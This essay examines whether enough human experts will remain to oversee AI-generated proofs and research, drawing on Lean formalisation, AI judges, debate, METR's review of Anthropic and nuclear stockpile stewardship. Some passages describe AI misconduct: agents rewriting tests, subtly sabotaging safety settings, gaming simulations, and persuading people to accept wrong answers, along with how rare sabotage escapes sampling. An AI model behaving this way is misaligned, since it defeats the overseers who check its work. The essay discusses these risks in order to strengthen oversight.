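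Months later, Lean had verified much of the argument, but to formalize the last step Fukui had to state a claim that he had never proved in his sixty pages. He had shown that a certain expression was not the square of a polynomial, and had treated this as if the expression could never equal a square number. But t² + 1, for example, isn't the square of a polynomial, and at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The reviewer could not have suspected an error without experience of many failed attempts, and Fukui then needed patience and a computer to locate it.

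*Asking the Right Question* (2026) extends this reasoning to oversight in general. It argues that as AI-generated arguments get further beyond what people can follow, formal proof can reduce the human job to "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant". If that is all people have to check, AI could prove far more theorems without mathematics needing many more experts.

### Saying what one meant

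That remaining job can be difficult, even for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been stating since 1859. The zeta function becomes infinite at the point 1, so it has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The library's definition therefore gave it one, which nobody had deliberately chosen. Fukui recounts that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal statement would have been false for that reason alone. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a report on the project that formalised the theory, showed that the value is about −0.98. The current formal statement excludes the point altogether.

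It took people who knew both number theory and Lean to catch this. But once a statement is in good order, others can get some independent assurance of what it means. After Alpöge released his proof, Andrew Sutherland used separately formalised results to connect the theorem to inequalities about whole numbers. One of them, which Jeffrey Lagarias found, concerns the sum of all the divisors of n. If H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, that sum is never more than

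H + e^H ln H.

The divisors of 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) add up to 28, and the formula gives about 28.3 for n = 12. Someone who has never studied the zeta function can try other numbers. These checks make a mistake in the definition of the zeta function easier to notice, though they don't confirm the theorem.

Most problems have had much less scrutiny than the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

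| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

Many of the 50 answers were trivial because the system had interpreted a technical term in a way that made the problem easy. In one case, Erdős had misstated the problem in print. A formal proof of any of these answers would have been valid but nearly useless.

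Most of the mathematicians on Feng and colleagues' team were not specialists in the relevant areas. These non-specialists quickly sorted the answers first so that a few specialists could concentrate on the promising ones, which suggests that people with less expertise can save specialists time. The slowest part was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the right problem. The number of solutions that seemed new fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts investigated them.

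The proof about Yang–Mills theory also needed human judges, although a computer had checked it in Lean. The official description of the prize problem requires the theory to satisfy axioms at least as strong as those in certain earlier works, so someone who knows quantum field theory has to judge whether the object in the proof qualifies. Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. They also complained that it gave too little credit to earlier work, a judgment that required knowing that work and that Lean cannot make.

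### Proofs that only people have read

Experts matter more when there is no formal proof. In February, OpenAI posted answers to all ten First Proof problems. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them, according to Scientific American. Six days after posting, OpenAI lowered its estimate to at least five and withdrew its answer to the second problem. It concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

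OpenAI has its own mathematicians, but one of its researchers was especially pleased with two answers because they came from "fields familiar to many of us", which suggests that general mathematical ability wasn't enough to judge the rest. Academic mathematicians sorted the right answers from the wrong ones without pay, and Bessis thinks the company might never have known which answers were right without them. He argues that mistakes in human proofs are usually fixable because the author had an idea that made sense, whereas a reader of an AI proof may not be able to find the idea.

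The second round, in June, replaced informal discussion with a process like journal refereeing. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had 30 specialists grade 39 AI solutions without knowing which system had written each one. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some solutions justified a key claim with the phrase "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

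Such a proof is especially likely to mislead a reader who doesn't know which steps are hard. An earlier experiment suggests that less experienced readers look in the wrong places. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read short purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas, while the mathematicians looked back and forth between lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from another.

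Specialists don't always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the June gradings to test automatic checkers. It left out one weak system and kept only the 16 of about 30 solutions on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements may have been about how serious an error was, but experts can also disagree about whether a proof is correct. When five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's proofs, four accepted a step that the AI had justified by "standard comparison theorems", the fifth rejected it, and they never settled the disagreement.

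Refereeing is also slow. The 30 referees met for two days, so grading took about 60 days of expert time, or a day and a half for each solution of at most 12 pages. At that rate, refereeing the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release would take about 1,100 days of expert time. Many of the papers came with formal proofs, which reduces the work, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the result claimed in the paper.

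Better AI systems will produce fewer wrong proofs to read. In the third round, whose results appeared on 14 October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Systems were scored from −1 to 1 on each problem, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. The system Siege solved only three problems but declined to answer five others, so its readers had at most two incorrect proofs to read.

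As errors become rarer, however, each one may be harder to catch. A referee who has read nineteen correct proofs in a row may check the next "standard argument" less carefully than one who expects half the proofs to be wrong.

### AI systems as judges

Overseers can also use AI to find the errors, though early results were mixed. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with more than 1,000 hours of human marking of university-level proofs, and found that several leading models, now out of date, marked too generously.

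More recent AI judges do better but still make mistakes. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of errors in 17 proofs that human reviewers had found flawed and 13 that they had called correct. If one proof is drawn at random from each group, the flawed one gets the worse rating 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two people with mathematical training reviewed 29 errors reported by an AI judge and confirmed 26 of them. The judge had reported the other three because the proof left out a case that an older human proof had included, though the statement being proved didn't require it.

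Suppose such a judge checks 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. An expert then reads the 180 flagged proofs instead of all 1,000. If she judges those correctly, 10 wrong proofs remain among the 910 accepted. But someone still has to read a sample of the proofs the judge passed, without the judge's help, to know that it catches 90% of the wrong ones and not 60%.

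The judge may also share the prover's blind spots, especially if both are versions of the same model. This is one reason Heidari and Mohseni want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked. They want this check even for an AI that is more accurate than people, because past accuracy can't guarantee that it will be accurate in a new area or that it is pursuing the aims its users gave it.

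Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. In two later experiments, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while the debaters could quote from the text.

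- Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
- Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 roughly 10% more accurately after a debate between AIs than after advice from a single AI.

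These results are encouraging for people who want to oversee AI with less expertise. But a judge who hasn't read a story can still see that a quotation from it supports one side. By contrast, if two AI systems disagree about whether a lemma in algebraic geometry applies, quoting the lemma may not help a judge who can't understand its conditions. Debate might break the dispute into steps simple enough for her to judge, but it is unclear how often that will work for research.

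A persuasive AI can make non-experts worse judges when there is no opponent to expose it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to assess the models' answers. The training made the models hardly any better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The models are now old, but the people assessing them had the same limits as people today.

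### Where a computer cannot check the answer

Most work outside mathematics has nothing like Lean. AI can propose millions of new crystal structures, but someone may have to make one to find out whether it exists and is stable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to shift the backlog in science to laboratory experiments. New drugs need volunteers for clinical trials, and recruiting enough volunteers would be harder if AI found treatments for ever smaller groups of patients. Simulations can weed out bad ideas, but they are often crude approximations. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are good at finding solutions that do well in a simulation by exploiting its faults.

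An overseer in these fields needs to know how to test a claim as well as follow an argument. Heidari and Mohseni point out that someone who can't program can't faithfully check a simulation-based method, however plausible the AI makes it sound.

Software is between these extremes, because people can prove things about a program but the program has to run on something. An overseer therefore has to know what a proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with many unusual inputs. The tests triggered a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on, which the proof about zlib didn't cover.

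Software security already has too few people to deal with AI's results. AI systems have found thousands of flaws in programs that volunteers and small teams maintain. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, about 4% were fixed. A maintainer has to decide whether a report is genuine, how urgent it is and whether the repair will break something else. This requires knowing the program, so an expert on prime numbers couldn't quickly take her place. AI can also write repairs, but someone who knows the program still has to be willing to accept them.

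### Noticing misconduct and deciding what to do

An overseer sometimes needs little expertise to notice misconduct. If an AI agent rewrites the test it has to pass, any programmer who reads the log can see that something is wrong. Subtler sabotage would take more expertise to notice. An agent helping to train another model could choose a setting that made a safety measure slightly less effective, and only someone who had trained such models might find the choice odd.

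Judging whether a whole company has its models under control is harder still. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

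This review required people who understood how companies train, test and monitor models, and who had access to unpublished information. METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version. An outsider with the same expertise could not have learned this from published documents. If companies share too little, adding more outside experts will do little for oversight.

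Deciding what to do about a risk depends less than any other oversight task on being able to do the AI's work. Deciding whether to release a model that is probably safe, for example, partly means deciding how much risk other people should bear. Ministers, judges and company boards routinely make such decisions on expert advice. They need to know which advisers to trust, and they need the authority to act.

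European law asks for something close to this mixture. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
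- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires overseers to be able to do the system's work, but interpreting a medical system's output correctly probably takes some medical knowledge.

The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. So there is little experience yet of what courts and regulators will accept as competent oversight. An AI system that proves theorems would not normally count as high-risk in any case.

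### How far a mathematician's training carries over

Prestige problems train mathematicians, but much of overseeing AI requires knowledge of machine learning, computer security, medicine or a particular piece of software. General ability doesn't easily make up for missing knowledge. For *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from different fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%.

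Some habits of reasoning transfer between fields. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students on everyday problems and found that training in psychology and medicine improved their statistical reasoning, but training in chemistry did not. This suggests that training in a discipline helps with other work when both call for the same kind of reasoning.

Mathematicians are trained to notice a missing case, to ask exactly what a statement means and to find the step on which an argument depends. These skills carry over well to writing software specifications, because a formal proof about a program is only as good as its statement of what the program should do. They also help in designing methods of oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported debate between AI systems with a result from the theory of computation. In an idealised setting, a judge with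 limited computing power who receives an answer and supporting evidence from one AI can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two AI systems debate with perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and is probably much larger. Working out whether this guarantee holds when the debaters are imperfect is close to ordinary research in mathematics.

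The skills carry over less well to reading an agent's logs or investigating a security flaw, where the overseer has to know how such systems normally behave. A mathematician can learn this, as Jacob Tsimerman presumably will at OpenAI. But someone who spent the same years studying machine learning or security, and never worked on a famous conjecture, would start with more of the relevant knowledge.

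Premise 4 is therefore largely true for AI-generated mathematics, at least for judging what a result means and for checking proofs that nobody has formalised. The premise is much weaker if it means that overseeing AI in general requires people who can solve prestige problems, because other kinds of oversight need their own specialists. Losing number theorists would affect those kinds of oversight only indirectly.

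The credit argument could still apply directly to those specialists. Machine-learning researchers also build careers by being the first to publish new results. If AI began to make discoveries before they did, as it has in mathematics, the people who best understand how the models work would lose credit.

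## How the supply of overseers could change over decades

Even if all credit for discovery in machine learning or mathematics vanished tomorrow, the number of experts would hardly change for several years, because the people who will qualify next year started training long ago. The size and timing of the eventual loss depend mostly on how long people train and work.

Suppose a field gains 100 new experts a year and each works for 35 years. It then has 3,500 experts, and 100 of them retire each year. Training takes eight years, about right for a mathematician who does a five-year doctorate and then three years as a postdoc. If the number of people starting training halves today and stays there, 100 people will still qualify each year for the next eight years, because they are already in training. After that, 50 qualify each year while 100 retire, so the field shrinks by 50 a year until year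 43, when the last of the larger cohorts has retired.

Some people already in training may also leave. The last column of the table shows the case where half of them quit at once, whatever stage they have reached.

| Year | Experts if only entry halves | Experts if half of current trainees also quit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 8 | 3,500 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 2,500 |
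| 35 | 2,150 | 1,750 |
| 43 | 1,750 | 1,750 |

If people quit during training, the whole decline would come eight years earlier. This is a real possibility, since the young mathematicians who told Brandenberger and colleagues they had become less likely to stay were all already in training. Early retirement would shrink the field even faster. If every expert retired five years sooner, the field would immediately lose 500 of them. Halving the number of new entrants alone would take 18 years to cause the same loss.

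Recovery is just as slow. If entry returned to 100 a year in year 20, the number of experts would keep falling until year 28, when the first of the new entrants qualified. It would then stay at 2,500 for 15 years, because 100 people would still be retiring each year. The small cohorts would start to retire in year 43, and the field would get back to 3,500 in year 63. It could recover sooner by training 150 people a year, but then 2,500 experts would have 1,200 trainees, or about one trainee for every two experts, compared with less than one for every four at the start.

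### Work that grows faster than the number of experts

Suppose also that the amount of AI work people need to check doubles every two years, so that it grows 32-fold in ten years. Even if AI deters nobody from training, each of the 3,500 experts would then have 32 times as much to check. Keeping each expert's load constant would take 112,000 experts by year 10, more than any reform of prizes or hiring could produce.

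Halving the number of new recruits adds surprisingly little to the load on each expert. In year 10, the load is 33 times its original level instead of 32. In year 20, it is about 1,240 times instead of 1,024, but growth in the work alone would push it to 1,240 six or seven months later. Even losing half of all experts only equals one doubling of the work, so each level of overload arrives two years sooner.

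On these assumptions the credit problem is a minor part of the oversight problem, and it would make more sense to reduce how much people have to read. But this depends on how fast the tools improve. If better software also doubles each expert's checking capacity every two years, the load per person stays level, and losing half of the experts then doubles it. So lost recruits matter most in the more hopeful case, where the tools improve as fast as the work grows.

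Checking has become cheaper in some fields and more expensive in others. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug roughly doubles every nine years.

The total number of experts can also hide losses in small specialities. Suppose only four people can judge proofs in an area, and each has an even chance of leaving without a successor. The chance that all four do is 1 in 16. In a field with 40 such areas, two or three would probably have nobody left, and extra experts in other areas might not help much.

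### Whether lost expertise can be rebuilt

Losing a speciality matters less if people can learn it again when they need it. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who imagines a library with proofs of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get to work. If AI systems become such guides, a later generation might revive a neglected area within a few years.

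Nuclear weapons design is a less encouraging case, because much of what designers know has never been written down. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie call this tacit knowledge. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody could. Such knowledge therefore passes mainly from person to person.

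For a 1995 study, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the two sociologists interviewed more than 40 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The programs that simulated a weapon had up to a million lines of code, but one designer said they accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Another considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. Designers used judgement where the programs fell short, and they learned it by working under senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. A recruit who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

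Attempts to copy existing bombs support what the designers said. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets took four more years to explode a copy, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master part of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The Soviet team also had to produce its own plutonium, so the four years don't measure how long it took to learn the design. Some designers wanted to prevent a ban on testing, so they had a reason to stress what could be learned only from tests. Simple weapons also tolerate more error than the advanced ones most interviewees had worked on. And rebuilding has one advantage over inventing, because people who know something is possible will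 keep trying when their first attempts fail.

The United States later had trouble remaking part of its own arsenal. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead that needed a secret material called Fogbank. The NNSA had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility.

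The NNSA planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problem cost $69 million: $22 million for Fogbank itself, $23 million for developing a substitute, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

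According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and the problem arose because modern cleaning removed it. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew might not have prevented the problem.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames the delay on bad management rather than a shortage of expertise. GAO also puts most of the blame on management. The NNSA had recognised Fogbank as one of the project's greatest risks, but cut funding for the pilot facility and left too little time for problems. Both explanations can be true, because the loss of expertise created the risk that the managers then handled badly. The outcome is mildly reassuring because the agency did learn to make Fogbank again, although it had plenty of money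 and knew exactly what it was missing.

### Keeping experts after the tests ended

The weapons designers are also a rare example of experts whom a government deliberately kept on after they lost their main way of proving themselves. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. Before then, designers competed fiercely to have their ideas tested. One told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty got onto the schedule, and that he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their proposals.

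The stockpile stewardship programme replaced this contest with the job of judging, without test explosions, whether ageing weapons would still work. The laboratories got some of the world's fastest computers and new equipment for experiments, which gave designers something to practise on, much as compulsory simulator sessions do for pilots. The designers' judgement also carried official weight, because the laboratories' directors had to report on the condition of the weapons every year.

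Some of the new work could also win recognition outside classified research. In December 2022, a fusion experiment at the Livermore laboratory became the first in any laboratory to release more energy than its lasers had delivered to the target. Mathematics might similarly keep people by giving them hard new goals that outsiders can recognise, but few goals come with funding on the scale of Livermore's laser facility, which cost about $3.5 billion.

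The cost of the whole effort is hard to compare with the cost of training overseers, because most of the money goes to weapons and buildings. The NNSA estimated it spent $2.1 billion refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008, or about $350 million a year. In February 2026, GAO counted 28 major construction projects that would together cost more than $30 billion. Those already under way were $4.8 billion over budget, and their delays added up to 30 years.

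Training is cheap by comparison. The Dartmouth professor's estimate implies a cost of $100,000 a year per doctoral student, so all 800 trainees in the example would cost $80 million a year. Replacing the half who no longer come would cost $40 million a year, if money were enough to attract replacements.

It is harder to tell how well stewardship has worked. The laboratories have vouched for the weapons for more than 30 years, but no explosion has tested whether they are right. The designers interviewed in the study remembered an earlier three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Senior people left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on one ingredient. Los Alamos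 staff who met in 1993 feared a repeat, and one of them expected "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons.

People who oversee AI could make a similar mistake in areas where there is no independent way to check an AI's answers. Fewer visible errors could mean that the systems have improved, or that the remaining overseers have stopped finding errors.

Keeping experts also doesn't ensure that anyone listens to them. GAO describes another refurbishment, of the B61 bomb, in which the NNSA assumed that computer modelling would be enough to get a component right, but some physical tests then failed. Reviewers from Livermore recommended more tests and a delay in production, but the NNSA went ahead to stay on schedule. The Air Force's lead officer on the project should have raised the alarm, but according to Air Force officials, he lacked the technical and managerial expertise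 to do so.

### If only today's experts matter

All these timescales may be too long to matter. A student who starts an eight-year training now will qualify at the end of 2034, and some forecasters expect AI to surpass human researchers well before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

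Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their own models.

Forecasts that change this quickly can also reverse. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reported that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised the figure to about 75%. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*,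 records that a wave of people shortened their forecasts in November, though many sceptics remained.

If the short forecasts are right, the shrinking intake in the example hardly matters, and the argument from credit becomes much weaker. The argument from skill is weakened less, because deskilling affects people who are overseeing AI now.

Credit would still matter right away, because it influences how today's experts spend their time. Suppose the 3,500 experts each spend 5% of their time overseeing AI, the equivalent of 175 full-time people. If universities and journals rewarded this work enough to raise the share to 10%, the total would double to 350. That would offset the loss of half the experts, and it could happen within a year or two.

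The forecast also depends on nobody slowing AI development, and Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause or at least a much slower pace. If development does slow, new experts become valuable again, because a pause is meant to give people time to work out how to control the systems. A long pause with nobody in training would waste part of that time. Someone who gives short timelines a 50% chance should therefore value training a new overseer about half as much as they otherwise would, which may still be enough to justify the training.

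### Mathematicians who move into AI safety

People who leave mathematics may also go straight into overseeing AI. The best-known example is Jacob Tsimerman, who is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI's safety team. He worked in number theory until recently, according to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026). BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reports that he won his Fields Medal partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, and that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time.

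Such moves could more than make up for the losses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who train in mathematics end up overseeing AI. If only 50 of those 100 train, 5 become overseers. If more than 5 of the other 50 go into overseeing AI by another route, the total number of overseers rises. A share above 10% seems plausible, since these people avoided mathematics because they had noticed what AI can do. But nobody has measured this share, and many may instead choose finance or jobs making AI more capable.

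Experienced people can also move into oversight much faster than a university can train new ones, but each can move only once. Tsimerman brings two decades of mathematics with him, much more than someone who skips the doctorate. If established mathematicians move now and few young people replace them, oversight will have more skilled people in 2030 but possibly fewer in 2050.

The move also depended on the old system of credit. The day after his press conference, Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety "as much as I can". A mathematician with no medal would have had a much smaller audience. If solving prestigious problems no longer makes mathematicians famous, AI safety will need other ways to attract talented people.

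The supply of independent overseers also depends on where people move. A researcher on a company's safety team can see its unreleased models, but can't provide an independent check on the company. An outside evaluator such as METR can provide that check, but it has to compete with the companies for the same people.

### Leaving oversight to AI

A shortage of human overseers might not matter if AI systems can do the overseeing. They already help judge proofs, and in principle companies can run as many copies as they need. People would then have to check only the AI overseers, which might take very few people.

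A few specialists could estimate how often an AI judge is wrong by checking a random sample of its verdicts. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the judge had assessed 40,000 proofs or 40 million, so the number of experts would no longer have to grow with the volume of work. If each check took a day and a half, as it did for referees in the second round of First Proof, the sample would take 600 days of work, or about a year for three people.

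But sampling is bad at finding rare errors, even though it measures common ones well. If an AI system sabotaged one result in 10,000, a sample of 400 would have only a 4% chance of including a sabotaged result. Even then, a specialist would need to be very good to recognise the sabotage.

It is also unclear whether anyone would keep paying those three people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power or any single failure causing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill those roles more cheaply, organisations that insist on using people fall behind their competitors, and those in charge have less reason to care what people want. Changes in one area make it harder to resist changes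 in the others. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to protect workers.

Human oversight could fade in the same way. A company whose AI judge has done well might cut its human checkers by 10%, find no increase in known errors and cut another 10% the following year. After ten such cuts it has 35% of its checkers left, and after twenty it has 12%. Each cut looks sensible, partly because fewer checkers find fewer errors. Students see no jobs in checking and train for something else. Timothy Gowers, quoted in Understanding AI, says mathematics could end up with a vastly larger literature and no community of experts who understand it.

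Kulveit and colleagues argue about what could happen, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. A good reply to their argument is that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people that they were losing control and help them prevent it. That works if the advisers are trustworthy and people act on the warning. But establishing that the advisers are trustworthy is part of the job of human overseers, and the B61 project shows how easily a schedule can keep people from acting on a warning.

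The reply is strongest while people can still test the advisers themselves. Testing them might take only a few specialists in each area. By one insider's estimate, the United States had only about 50 good weapons designers in the late 1980s. But even a small group needs successors. For an area to have three new specialists in 2046, their training has to start by 2038, when the AI judges may have gone years without an obvious mistake.
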